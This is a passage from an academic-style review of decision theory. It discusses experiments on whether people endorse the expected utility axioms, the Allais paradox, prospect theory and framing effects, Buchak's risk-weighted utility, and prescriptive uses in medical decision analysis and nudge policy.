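The comparison isn't perfect, because people who selected the opposite rule tended to score lower on questions about the instructions. When people in the laboratory had selected both a condition and its opposite and saw the two side by side, most dropped one, nearly always the opposite. People can tell the rules apart, but the evidence for this comes from which rules they selected, and the online revisions add little to it.

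Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They confirm that people say they want to follow the axioms, but find that people regard violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that the other axioms may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. For branch independence, the original data contain too few conflicts to settle the question.

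Experimenters can also avoid pressure by not mentioning the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe a survey in which Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people how they would invest for retirement. The survey presented the same decision in several forms, which the axioms imply people should answer alike, and the researchers then pointed out where a person's answers differed. Herweg and colleagues report that respondents on average moved towards what independence implies when they saw simple and compound lotteries together. They add that people who reconsider earlier choices tend to become more consistent with expected utility even when nobody has taught them the axioms. These results are better evidence for independence than the online revisions, because the subjects had no rule to obey. But the results may still show only that people want to give the same answer when they learn that two questions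 are equivalent.

### Giving people a reason to refuse

Nielsen and Rehbeck never showed their subjects a reason to reject an axiom. Subjects chose rules from pictures that made the rules look simple, and they saw the lotteries as bare lists of prizes and probabilities. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball object that this design encourages people to endorse the axioms and removes any influence in the other direction.

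Herweg and colleagues changed the design in several ways. They left out the absurd rules, because these may have made the others look better by contrast, and they called the axioms "choice assistants". Their subjects reviewed all their choices under an axiom together, including those that obeyed it. For their main results, they showed 237 students in Bonn what each lottery would pay on every number from 1 to 100, as in this pair:

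| | Numbers 1–18 | Numbers 19–38 | Numbers 39–80 | Numbers 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | nothing | €30 | €9 | nothing |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | nothing | €30 |

Lotteries A and B both give a 20 per cent chance of €30. A also gives a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent for B, so A stochastically dominates B. But someone who takes A and draws a number above 80 gets nothing and sees that B would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting their choice in that case might reasonably take B, much as someone who compares gambles ticket by ticket could make the Allais choices on Hagen's table.

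Far fewer people now endorsed the axioms. Eighty-three per cent endorsed stochastic dominance, 68 per cent transitivity and 40 per cent branch independence. Only 54 per cent endorsed the condition that two lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities are interchangeable, which Savage needed to use his ticket table. (Herweg and colleagues call this condition consistency, but it is not the one Nielsen and Rehbeck tested under that name.) People who endorsed an axiom again violated it about as often as those who didn't, in 41 per cent of cases compared with 39 per cent.

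Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions, 70 per cent were intentional. The share was 45 per cent for stochastic dominance, 73 per cent for transitivity, 75 per cent for interchangeable lotteries and 91 per cent for branch independence. They report that 52 per cent of the subjects they could classify intentionally violated at least one axiom. This is about 23 per cent of all subjects, because they could classify fewer than half.

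"Intentional" is too strong a word for many of these cases. The person had first endorsed the axiom and then given it up in only 29 per cent of them. In the rest, the person had never selected the axiom, which is not the same as rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck say of their own experiment that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to select it. If such a person breaks the rule without understanding how, and then changes nothing, Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional.

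Nielsen and Rehbeck's method has the opposite bias, because they offered revisions only to people who had selected an axiom, and so left out those who had rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues leave out the same people, the intentional share falls to 13 per cent for stochastic dominance and to under half for transitivity and interchangeable lotteries. The two experiments disagree most about branch independence, the condition that the Allais choices violate, where the share is still 63 per cent, though from too few cases to rule out chance.

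How the lotteries appear on the screen also affects people's choices. Herweg and colleagues showed 112 more people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, and none of them chose a dominated lottery. With the fuller display, 52 per cent had done so at least once. The plain list makes dominance easy to see, but it also hides the information that could cause regret, so we can't tell from this difference whether the earlier choices were oversights or were made for a reason.

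### Inertia and near-ties

Some people leave a conflict unresolved because they are tired. In the main laboratory experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40 per cent at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, subjects had to pay $1 to make their own choices, which led them to select more rules and so face more conflicts. The share they left unresolved in that version rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

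Fatigue does not fully explain why subjects left conflicts unresolved. Those in the laboratory could keep their earlier decisions by doing nothing, but those online had to say whether they wanted to keep each of the rule and their choices, and they still left 40 per cent of their conflicts with independence unresolved. Some of them may think that a rule is right in general but has exceptions, which Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, cited by Nielsen and Rehbeck, regard as a natural position. It is a reasonable attitude to a rule of thumb, but the independence axiom applies to every lottery, so someone who makes an exception has rejected it as an axiom.

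People also give up very little by changing a choice to follow a rule if the two lotteries seem almost equally good to them. One participant told Nielsen and Rehbeck that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching all of them. The prizes in these experiments were at most $30, so the results don't show whether the same person would follow the independence axiom despite strongly preferring a guaranteed $500,000.

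People who reason more carefully were not more willing to adopt independence. The online subjects took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Among those with below-average scores, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 per cent changed their choices and 30 per cent dropped the axiom. People who dropped it also took longer to respond, 41 seconds compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. These are only correlations, and the slower people may have been confused. But if we follow Allais and give more weight to careful thinkers, the high scorers' responses don't favour either side.

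### Can acceptance justify a norm?

Suppose a better experiment removed all these problems and found that 80 per cent of people who understood independence and had heard the best arguments on both sides accepted it. That would not show that the other 20 per cent were irrational. When many people add up a column of figures and get the same total, their agreement is good evidence that the total is right, because we have other reasons to trust their arithmetic. We have no comparable check on their judgement about independence. They might agree because they see that the axiom is right, or because they tend to approve of simple rules, a tendency MacCrimmon and Larsson seem to have found in their own subjects.

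Gilboa avoids this problem by making rationality relative to the person, but he gives up the claim that expected utility is the standard for everyone. His definition also counts a choice as rational if the person stands by it because they misunderstood the analysis. He could require people to understand the analysis, but experimenters would then need a test of understanding other than agreement, such as asking people to identify other choices that the axiom forbids.

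The evidence could count more strongly against a universal norm than for one. If rationality requires independence, no rational person who fully understands it can reject it, so to refute the requirement Allais needs to show only that some such people do. Mongin thinks the experiments of the 1970s support the claim that they do, because some subjects kept their Allais choices after reading Savage's argument, and others preferred the certainty rule when they compared it with the axioms.

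But it is hard to say which subjects were rational. Mongin proposes counting those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorse. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who had selected the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit that rule in 31 per cent of 216 conflicts. Mongin's proposal would count them as rational, although their rule tells them to prefer the mixture containing the lottery they like less. So agreement between rules and choices can't be enough, and we also have to ask whether a person has a good reason for the rule. Someone who keeps the Allais choices and explains why certainty matters to them is stronger evidence against independence than any number of people who leave their choices unchanged without explanation. MacCrimmon may have put pressure on his subjects when he interviewed them, but he did ask for such explanations. Reports of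 the recent experiments include very few.

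## Behavioural economics: rejected as description, kept as a standard

A few of Allais's followers asked subjects for their reasons, but most experimenters only counted choices. According to Mongin, economists came to treat the Allais choices mainly as evidence about behaviour from the late 1970s. The best-known experiments of that period, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, helped to persuade economists that expected utility theory describes behaviour badly. Most economists nevertheless kept it as the standard of rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is still the usual view.

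### The certainty effect

In their 1979 article *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university teachers a version of the Allais choices with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds:

| Choice | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| First | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Second | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% |
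| Second | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |

Taking a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 away from both options in the first choice gives the second choice, so independence requires the same preference in both. Kahneman and Tversky reported majorities of 82 and 83 per cent in the two choices, and said that 61 per cent of people were in the majority both times. These figures can't all be right, because majorities of that size must overlap by at least 65 per cent. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko tried to reconstruct the individual answers, got minus three people for one combination, and suggested a rounding or reporting error. The error is too small to change the result.

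Allais also proposed a test, now called the common ratio problem, in which both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe a version in which one participant in ten, drawn at random, had a chance to play for real money. Offered $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, 78 per cent took the $30. Offered a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent chose the chance of $45. If the utility of winning nothing is set at 0, expected utility theory takes the first majority's choice to imply u($30) > 0.80 u($45). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 u($30) > 0.20 u($45), but the second majority's choice implies the reverse.

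Doctors responded in much the same way to a question about tumours. Of 72 physicians at a medical meeting in California, 65 per cent preferred a certain 18 years of life to an 80 per cent chance of 30 years and a 20 per cent chance of imminent death. When the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 18 years and a 20 per cent chance of 30 years, 68 per cent preferred the treatment that offered 30 years.

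### How prospect theory fits the Allais choices

Prospect theory replaces both parts of the expected utility formula. In place of the utility of a person's final wealth, it has a value v for each gain or loss, measured from a reference point that is usually the person's present position. In place of each probability, it has a decision weight w. A gamble with a chance p of x, a chance q of y and otherwise no change is worth

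w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)

The value curve gets flatter as gains or losses grow, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200 for both gains and losses. The curve is steeper for losses than for gains, which explains why most people refuse to bet on a coin toss at even stakes. The weights are higher than small probabilities and lower than moderate or large ones. Impossible events have a weight of 0 and certain events a weight of 1, and the weights change sharply near probabilities of 0 and 1.

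To see how this produces the Allais choices, let $500,000 have a value of 1 and $2.5 million a value of 1.3. Let the weights be w(0.10) = 0.15, w(0.11) = 0.16 and w(0.89) = 0.77. These numbers are illustrative, but they have the shape the theory requires.

Gamble 1: 1

Gamble 2: 0.77 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.965

Gamble 3: 0.16 × 1 = 0.16

Gamble 4: 0.15 × 1.3 = 0.195

This person picks 1 and 4. With the true probabilities in place of the weights, Gamble 2 would be worth 0.89 + 0.13 = 1.02, and the person would pick 2 and 4. The weights change the choice because they make 11 percentage points worth more next to certainty than next to zero. Lowering the chance of $500,000 from 100 to 89 per cent reduces the value by 0.23, while lowering it from 11 per cent to zero reduces it by only 0.16. In both cases the person gains a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, worth 0.195, which is less than the first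 loss but more than the second.

Stecher and two co-authors (2020) propose instead that people dislike the prospect of receiving nothing. They report that their experiments support this "zero effect" but give weak or no evidence that certainty itself matters. Gamble 1 is the only one of Allais's four gambles that can't leave a person with nothing, so his problem doesn't distinguish this effect from a preference for certainty.

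### How common the Allais choices are

Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the Allais pattern is "a fragile empirical finding". Some of the clearest comparisons come from John Conlisk, who in 1989 presented the same imaginary millions in two ways, and from Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, who tested both students and a representative sample of the Dutch population. Aurélien Baillon and others found the opposite of Allais's pattern. Blavatskyy and colleagues report the following figures:

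| Experiment | People | Fit expected utility | Allais choices | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, usual presentation | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, imaginary millions, in three steps | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample, imaginary millions | 401 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch sample, small real prizes | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
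| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 74 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and others, small real prizes | 155 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Allais's design favours the pattern he was looking for. Gamble 2 takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize in Gamble 1 and moves ten to the top prize and one to nothing. This makes the chances of winning in Gambles 3 and 4 look almost the same. In the last experiment in the table, the points were split nearly evenly, and people tended to choose the equivalents of Gambles 2 and 3. The Allais pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's version, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500.

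The review gives limited support to expected utility as a description of behaviour. Choices 2 and 3 violate independence just as 1 and 4 do, so changing the design can alter the direction of the violations without removing them. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would fit the theory half the time, so a 50 per cent fit is poor. The theory does best with small real prizes, but so would the simpler rule of taking the higher average payoff. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that larger prizes make the Allais choices more likely, especially when the money is real. They infer that people are more likely to make these choices in the rare real decisions with very high stakes.

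In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) re-examined 14,909 observations from 143 designs and found that the common ratio effect, too, depends systematically on how experimenters set up the choice.

### Framing and hidden dominance

A theorist can accommodate the Allais choices by dropping the independence axiom, but Tversky and Kahneman looked for violations that no theory of rational choice could accommodate. The most famous is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 Americans unless the government acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. A second group chose between what appear to be the same programmes, described as 400 deaths for certain and a two-thirds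 chance of 600 deaths, and only 22 per cent took the certain option.

Prospect theory explains the reversal by a change of reference point. Suppose that the value of saving lives is the square root of the number saved, that the value of losing lives is minus the square root of the number lost, and that the weights equal the probabilities. Then

Save 200: √200 ≈ 14.1

One-third chance of saving 600: ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

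Lose 400: −√400 = −20

Two-thirds chance of losing 600: −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3

The certain option wins in the first pair and loses in the second.

Some critics deny that the descriptions are equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader may reasonably hope that some of them survive. This is a fair objection to the disease problem, but it doesn't apply to another pair of problems that Tversky and Kahneman used. They asked one group to assume they were $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. They asked another group to assume they were $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. In the first group 72 per cent took the sure gain, and in the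 second 64 per cent gambled.

They also showed that people will choose a dominated option if the wording hides the dominance. A person draws a marble from a box, and its colour decides what they win or lose:

| Option | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%: nothing | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| B | 90%: nothing | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
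| C | 90%: nothing | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | – | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: nothing | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | – | 2%: lose $15 |

B pays at least as much as A on every colour, and all 88 people who compared the two chose B. C is A with its two identical losses merged, and D is B with its two identical wins merged. Yet 58 per cent of the 124 people who compared C with D chose C, which has two ways of winning and one of losing.

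### Why one theory cannot do both jobs

Tversky and Kahneman ranked four principles behind expected utility by how hard it is to deny that a rational person follows them. At the top is invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Dominance comes next, then transitivity. At the bottom is cancellation, their name for the idea behind independence and the sure-thing principle. They wrote that many authors had rejected cancellation, and that one could question transitivity, but that invariance and dominance seemed essential. Their argument then has three premises:

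- An adequate theory of rational choice must include invariance and dominance.
- People regularly violate both when the equivalence or the dominance is hard to see.
- An accurate theory of actual choice must allow for these violations.

No theory can therefore be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate.

The argument is valid, but an economist might reply that people rarely make such mistakes when the stakes are high, when they have practice, or when they face competition. Tversky and Kahneman thought that these claims need evidence in each case. Incentives make people pay attention, which won't help if they have misunderstood the problem. Practice helps only when people get quick, clear feedback. Even markets full of experts can leave errors in place. At American racetracks, the odds on the winner are about right, but bettors underestimate the chance that the favourite will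 finish second or third, so someone who bets against the crowd can make money on average.

The conclusion does not single out expected utility as the normative standard. A theory can satisfy invariance and dominance without independence. For example, a rule that values each dollar by the cube of the chance of getting it would pass the test and still recommend the Allais choices.

Tversky and Kahneman did offer some evidence for cancellation. They presented the common ratio problem as a two-stage game. A player has a 75 per cent chance of leaving the game with nothing at the first stage, and otherwise gets either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. The player must choose between these before the first stage. The overall chances are still 25 per cent for $30 and 20 per cent for $45, but now 74 per cent of people took the $30. They ignored the first stage, as cancellation requires.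 From results like this, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people follow cancellation when it is easy to apply and violate it when it isn't, as they do with dominance.

The comparison with dominance is weaker than it looks. Once people see that B pays at least as much as A on every colour, it is hard to find a reason to choose A. But Tversky and Kahneman also say that people in the two-stage game treat an uncertain $30 as certain, which they call "pseudo-certainty". If that is an illusion, the two-stage presentation may be the one that misleads people. With Savage's ticket table, too, people have to decide which presentation to trust.

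### The normative turn

The economist Richard Thaler, who built much of behavioural economics on this work, concluded in his Nobel lecture of December 2017 that economics needs "two completely different types of theories: normative and descriptive" (quoted in Małecka). Traditional theories such as expected utility would characterise the best choices and serve as benchmarks, and new theories would describe what people do. Thaler had written in 1991 that evidence of people violating the axioms does not necessarily count against the axioms as an ideal.

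Expected utility theory needs a separate defence as an ideal, and Kahneman and Tversky largely left that defence to others. They needed only an accepted standard against which to measure departures. In 1979 they observed that economists generally accepted the theory as a normative model and usually assumed that all reasonable people would wish to obey its axioms. By then, Slovic and Tversky had found that many people kept the Allais choices after reading the argument against them.

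The historian Wade Hands suggests that economists made the "normative turn" to protect the theory, which fits this period better than it fits Marschak or Samuelson. Another historian, Floris Heukelom, argues that Kahneman and Tversky won over mainstream economists partly because they presented expected utility as a normative theory. Economists could then accept the new evidence without giving up their old theory. Heukelom also points out that psychologists already distinguished normative from descriptive theories, so Kahneman and Tversky did not have to invent the distinction to persuade economists.

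Measuring behaviour against expected utility also shaped the new theories of how people choose. Prospect theory keeps the structure of the expected utility formula and describes people by how their values and weights differ from the standard ones. This made it easy for economists to use, but a theory that started from people's rules of thumb would have looked very different.

### Norms in the choice of descriptive theories

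Economists have not kept the two kinds of theory fully separate. Starmer shows that leading theorists rejected descriptions of behaviour for allowing irrational choices. Peter Fishburn, Mark Machina and John Quiggin all criticised models with simple decision weights because these models allow people to choose dominated options.

For example, suppose w(0.05) = 0.09 and w(0.10) = 0.15, and the value of money equals the amount. A 10 per cent chance of $100 is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15. A 5 per cent chance of $100 together with a 5 per cent chance of $99 is worth 0.09 × 100 + 0.09 × 99 = 17.91, although it is plainly worse.

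Machina wrote in 1982 that prospect theory was "unacceptable as a descriptive model of behavior toward risk" because it allowed people to choose dominated options. Tversky and Kahneman replied that people do choose such options, as in the marble problem. Starmer adds that economists have made little effort to explain violations of dominance or the effects of wording.

Guala (2001), in *The logic of normative falsification*, sees a similar influence on the new theories of the early 1980s. Machina's and Quiggin's theories gave up independence but kept transitivity and dominance, so they satisfied Allais's abstract definition of rationality. Theorists could present them as accounts of rational choice that also fitted the evidence. In Guala's account, theories that gave up transitivity, such as regret theory, counted only as descriptions of behaviour.

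Starmer objects to such commitments only when economists treat them as evidence. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos argued that a research programme needs some principles that its members don't abandon at the first contrary result. These principles help researchers choose which problems to work on and keep them from adding a new exception for every anomaly.

A commitment to dominance led Quiggin to a better general theory. To rule out dominated choices, he applied the weights to the chance of getting at least a certain amount. In the example above, the second gamble gives a 10 per cent chance of at least $99 and a 5 per cent chance of one more dollar, so it is worth 0.15 × 99 + 0.09 × 1 = 14.94, which is less than 15. His theory also handles any number of outcomes without valuing a gamble more highly when a prize is split into parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) adopted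 weights of this kind in a new version of prospect theory. But the new formula never favours a dominated gamble, so it can't explain why 58 per cent of people chose C in the marble problem.

### Ecological rationality

Gerd Gigerenzer, the critic of "as if" models, rejects the standard itself. He argues that we should judge a way of deciding by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it works in the environment where people use it, rather than by whether the resulting choices are consistent with one another. For example, someone who confidently expects to win the lottery every week can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still go broke.

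Saving for retirement is one of the standard examples. An investor who wants the best balance of risk and return needs to know each investment's average return and how the returns move together. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of calculating the best portfolio with the rule of dividing the money equally among the investments. None of the 14 did consistently better than equal division across seven data sets. The methods rely on estimates from past returns, and errors in those estimates cancelled the gains from calculating.

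A defender of expected utility can accept this result, because dividing the money equally may be the choice with the highest expected utility when estimates are unreliable and calculation takes a lot of effort. Gigerenzer would answer that nobody can do the calculation that would show this in an uncertain world, so the theory doesn't help the investor decide. He seems right about the method of deciding. But he also needs a measure of success to say that a rule "works", and adjusting returns for risk already requires an assumption about how much risk an investor should accept.

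Gigerenzer has also argued that some supposed biases depend on how psychologists word their questions. Blavatskyy and colleagues place their review in this tradition, and some of the studies they cite found fewer violations when people read about frequencies, such as 10 tickets in 100, instead of probabilities. This supports his criticism of those who call the Allais choices a fixed flaw in human reasoning. It doesn't show whether the choices are a mistake. The gambles happen once, with known chances, so there is no wider environment in which one rule could prove better than another.

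### Departures that may be rational

Other critics accept a general standard of rational choice but deny that it includes independence. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, observes that the coin-toss argument for independence is about how people should choose, yet it was key to persuading economists to adopt expected utility as a description of behaviour. He sees a growing tension between economists who want to predict rational behaviour and those who want to predict observed behaviour.

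In 1989 he defended people who stick to a plan that violates independence, using the example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as each of them. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

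The mother is being consistent, since she wanted one fair toss and has made it. According to Machina, someone with the Allais preferences can likewise stick to the plan of gambling for $2.5 million after avoiding an 89 per cent chance of winning nothing.

A defender of expected utility can reply that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different and better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat". If outcomes are described this way, the mother satisfies independence. Fairness is a good reason to distinguish these outcomes, but an equally good reason is harder to find in a gamble that affects only one person. The example therefore shows that past chances can matter, but not that they should matter in Allais's problem.

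Machina's defence also doesn't fit most of the people whose choices it might excuse. His consistent agent would choose the same way in the two-stage game as in the one-stage version, because the overall chances are the same. But 58 per cent of people chose the $45 gamble in the one-stage version, and only 26 per cent chose it in the two-stage game.

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a more direct defence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a person choosing means to their ends has to settle three things: how good each outcome is, how likely it is, and how much weight to give the better possibilities in a gamble compared with the worse ones. Under expected utility theory, people may differ on the first two but must all settle the third in the same way. Buchak thinks rational people may differ on all three.

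Her formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r squares the probability, and let the utilities of nothing, $500,000 and $2.5 million be 0, 1 and 2:

Gamble 1: 1

Gamble 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

Gamble 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

Gamble 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This person picks 1 and 4. With the same utilities, expected utility theory recommends 2 and 4.

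Buchak's formula has the same mathematical form as Quiggin's, but she interprets it differently. In prospect theory, a weight of 0.15 for a 10 per cent chance describes human psychology, and Kahneman and Tversky did not claim it was reasonable. Buchak's agent knows the chance is 10 per cent and cares about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities. Both interpretations can fit the same choices, so an experimenter who sees only the choices can't tell a distorted response to probability from a considered attitude to risk.

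Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a difficulty for this view in 2017. Someone who wins $500,000 still faces many risks in life, so the prize isn't a final outcome. If we replace each prize in the Allais gambles with the range of lives that might follow, Buchak's formula no longer recommends choices 1 and 4, at least on one natural way of making the replacement. Expected utility avoids this problem because independence allows a person to treat a risky future as a single outcome with the same expected utility, which makes the theory much easier to apply to a simplified decision. Buchak could still say that ease of use is a practical reason to adopt a rule, and that a person who prefers 1 and 4 has made no mistake.

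## Prescriptive uses: decision analysis and behavioural policy

Theorists can leave open whether someone who picks Gambles 1 and 4 has made a mistake, but a doctor treating a patient or an official designing a pension scheme has to decide what to recommend. Prescriptive work needs both a standard of good choice and an accurate account of how people respond to questions and options. These are hard to combine when the people who want help don't meet the standard.

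### Decision analysis

The statistician Howard Raiffa set out the best-known prescriptive use of expected utility in his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*. In a later memoir, also called *Decision Analysis*, he credits Ronald Howard with publishing the first paper on the subject, in 1966. Raiffa (2002) recalls becoming gradually disillusioned with classical statistics while teaching at Columbia University.

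Suppose that a patient with a damaged spine can walk short distances, in pain. An operation might cure her, change nothing or leave her unable to walk. An analyst would help her roughly as follows:

1. Break the problem up into the options, the uncertain events and the possible outcomes.
2. Elicit the probabilities. The surgeon puts the chance of a cure at 18 per cent, of no change at 60 per cent and of being unable to walk at 22 per cent.
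3. Elicit the utilities. A cure has a utility of 1 and being unable to walk has a utility of 0. The analyst asks what chance of a cure, with the rest being the chance of never walking again, would be exactly as good as her present state for certain. She says 50 per cent, so her present state has a utility of 0.50.
4. Compute. EU(operation) = 0.18 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0 = 0.48, which is less than 0.50, so she should not have the operation.
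5. Check the result and revise. The recommendation would change if the utility of her present state were below 0.45. Her answer is close to that, so the analyst asks again in a different way and invites her to reconsider if her answers conflict.

In the third step, the analyst interprets the patient's answer as if she already maximised expected utility. But the patient wants help because her unaided choices may not fit the theory, and this answer is an unaided choice. The assumption seemed safer in the 1950s, when, as Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) observe, the field appeared to have one general-purpose theory for both describing and recommending decisions.

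### Answers that carry the bias

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, show how much the form of the question matters. They asked economics students at the University of Murcia to imagine 13 years with moderate pain and anxiety, some trouble walking and washing, and no ability to work or study. The median student found this as good as a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of 13 healthy years and a 51 per cent chance of death, which gives the health state a utility of 0.49.

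In a later session, neither option was certain. The median student was indifferent between a 35 per cent chance of the same poor health and a 13 per cent chance of full health, with death as the alternative in both cases. This implies a utility of 0.13/0.35, or about 0.37. Under expected utility theory, the two methods should give the same number. The difference fits the pattern of the common ratio problem, in which people are more cautious when one option is certain.

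Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting such answers by using prospect theory to work out the utilities behind them. The analyst then puts those utilities into the expected utility formula to make a recommendation.

The simplest correction allows only for the way people weight probabilities. A common formula for the weight of a probability p is

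w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of about 0.42. The patient with the damaged spine said that her present state was as good as a 50 per cent chance of a cure, so

u(present state) = w(0.50) × 1 ≈ 0.42

The full correction also allows for loss aversion. If the patient takes her present state as the reference point, the gamble in the analyst's question offers her a gain of 1 − u or a loss of u. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 50 per cent chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.45. Her indifference then means that

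0.42 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.45 × u, so u ≈ 0.29

The surgeon's figures and her answer are the same in every row of this table:

| Interpretation of her answer | Utility of present state | Expected utility of operation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.48 | Don't operate |
| Probability weighting only | 0.42 | 0.43 | Operate |
| Weighting and loss aversion | 0.29 | 0.35 | Operate |

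The evidence for the correction is mixed. In the 2001 experiment, it removed the discrepancy between two common methods of measuring utility. The later study made 60 comparisons, pairing five methods with one another for two states of health and three lengths of life. Under expected utility with utility proportional to length of life, 44 of the comparisons showed significant differences. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's numbers reduced this only to 33. Correcting with numbers fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, but Bleichrodt and colleagues had chosen those numbers to make the methods agree.

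The students also seemed to distort probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. With the numbers fitted to the 13-year questions about the poorer state of health, an answer of 50 per cent would correspond to a utility of about 0.35 instead of 0.29, and loss aversion would account for almost all of the correction. A doctor who used standard numbers could therefore correct for a bias the patient doesn't have.

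An analyst might avoid using options with a certain outcome. The two methods that compared one risky option with another gave similar results under expected utility without any correction, as long as utility was proportional to length of life. That makes them convenient, but their agreement doesn't show that either is correct.

### A bias or an attitude to risk?

Even a perfect estimate of the weights would not show that the patient has made a mistake. Suppose she knows exactly what a 50 per cent chance is and, like the people Lara Buchak defends, deliberately gives less weight to the better possibilities in a gamble. If her weights are the same as before, her present state still has a utility of 0.42. But she will also apply those weights to the operation. It gives her a 78 per cent chance of ending up at least as well off as she is now, with a weight of about 0.59, and an 18 per cent chance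 of a cure, with a weight of about 0.25. To her it is therefore worth

0.59 × 0.42 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.39

This is less than 0.42, so she refuses the operation. An analyst who treats her weights as a bias will advise her to have it. The analyst and the patient disagree about whether a rational person may weight the outcomes this way, and her answer of 50 per cent can't show which of them is right.

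The analyst could ask her what she had in mind. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their correction only when an interactive session is impossible, such as when a patient is unconscious and the doctor has her conflicting answers to an old survey about imaginary treatments. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the proposal treats such conflicts as errors in measuring the patient's real values. This assumes that the patient had values that fit expected utility, or could have formed them with help.

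### Nudges and latent preferences

Behavioural economists make a similar assumption when they design policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that officials and employers can steer people towards better choices by changing how they present options, without removing any. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. The cafeteria's director can't avoid influencing them, because she has to put something at the front, so she might as well put the fruit there and the cake at the back.

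Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". But if cafeteria customers choose cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front, their choices don't reveal which they judge to be better. Thaler and Sunstein's criterion is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. These imagined choices are supposed to reveal the latent preferences that ordinary errors hide.

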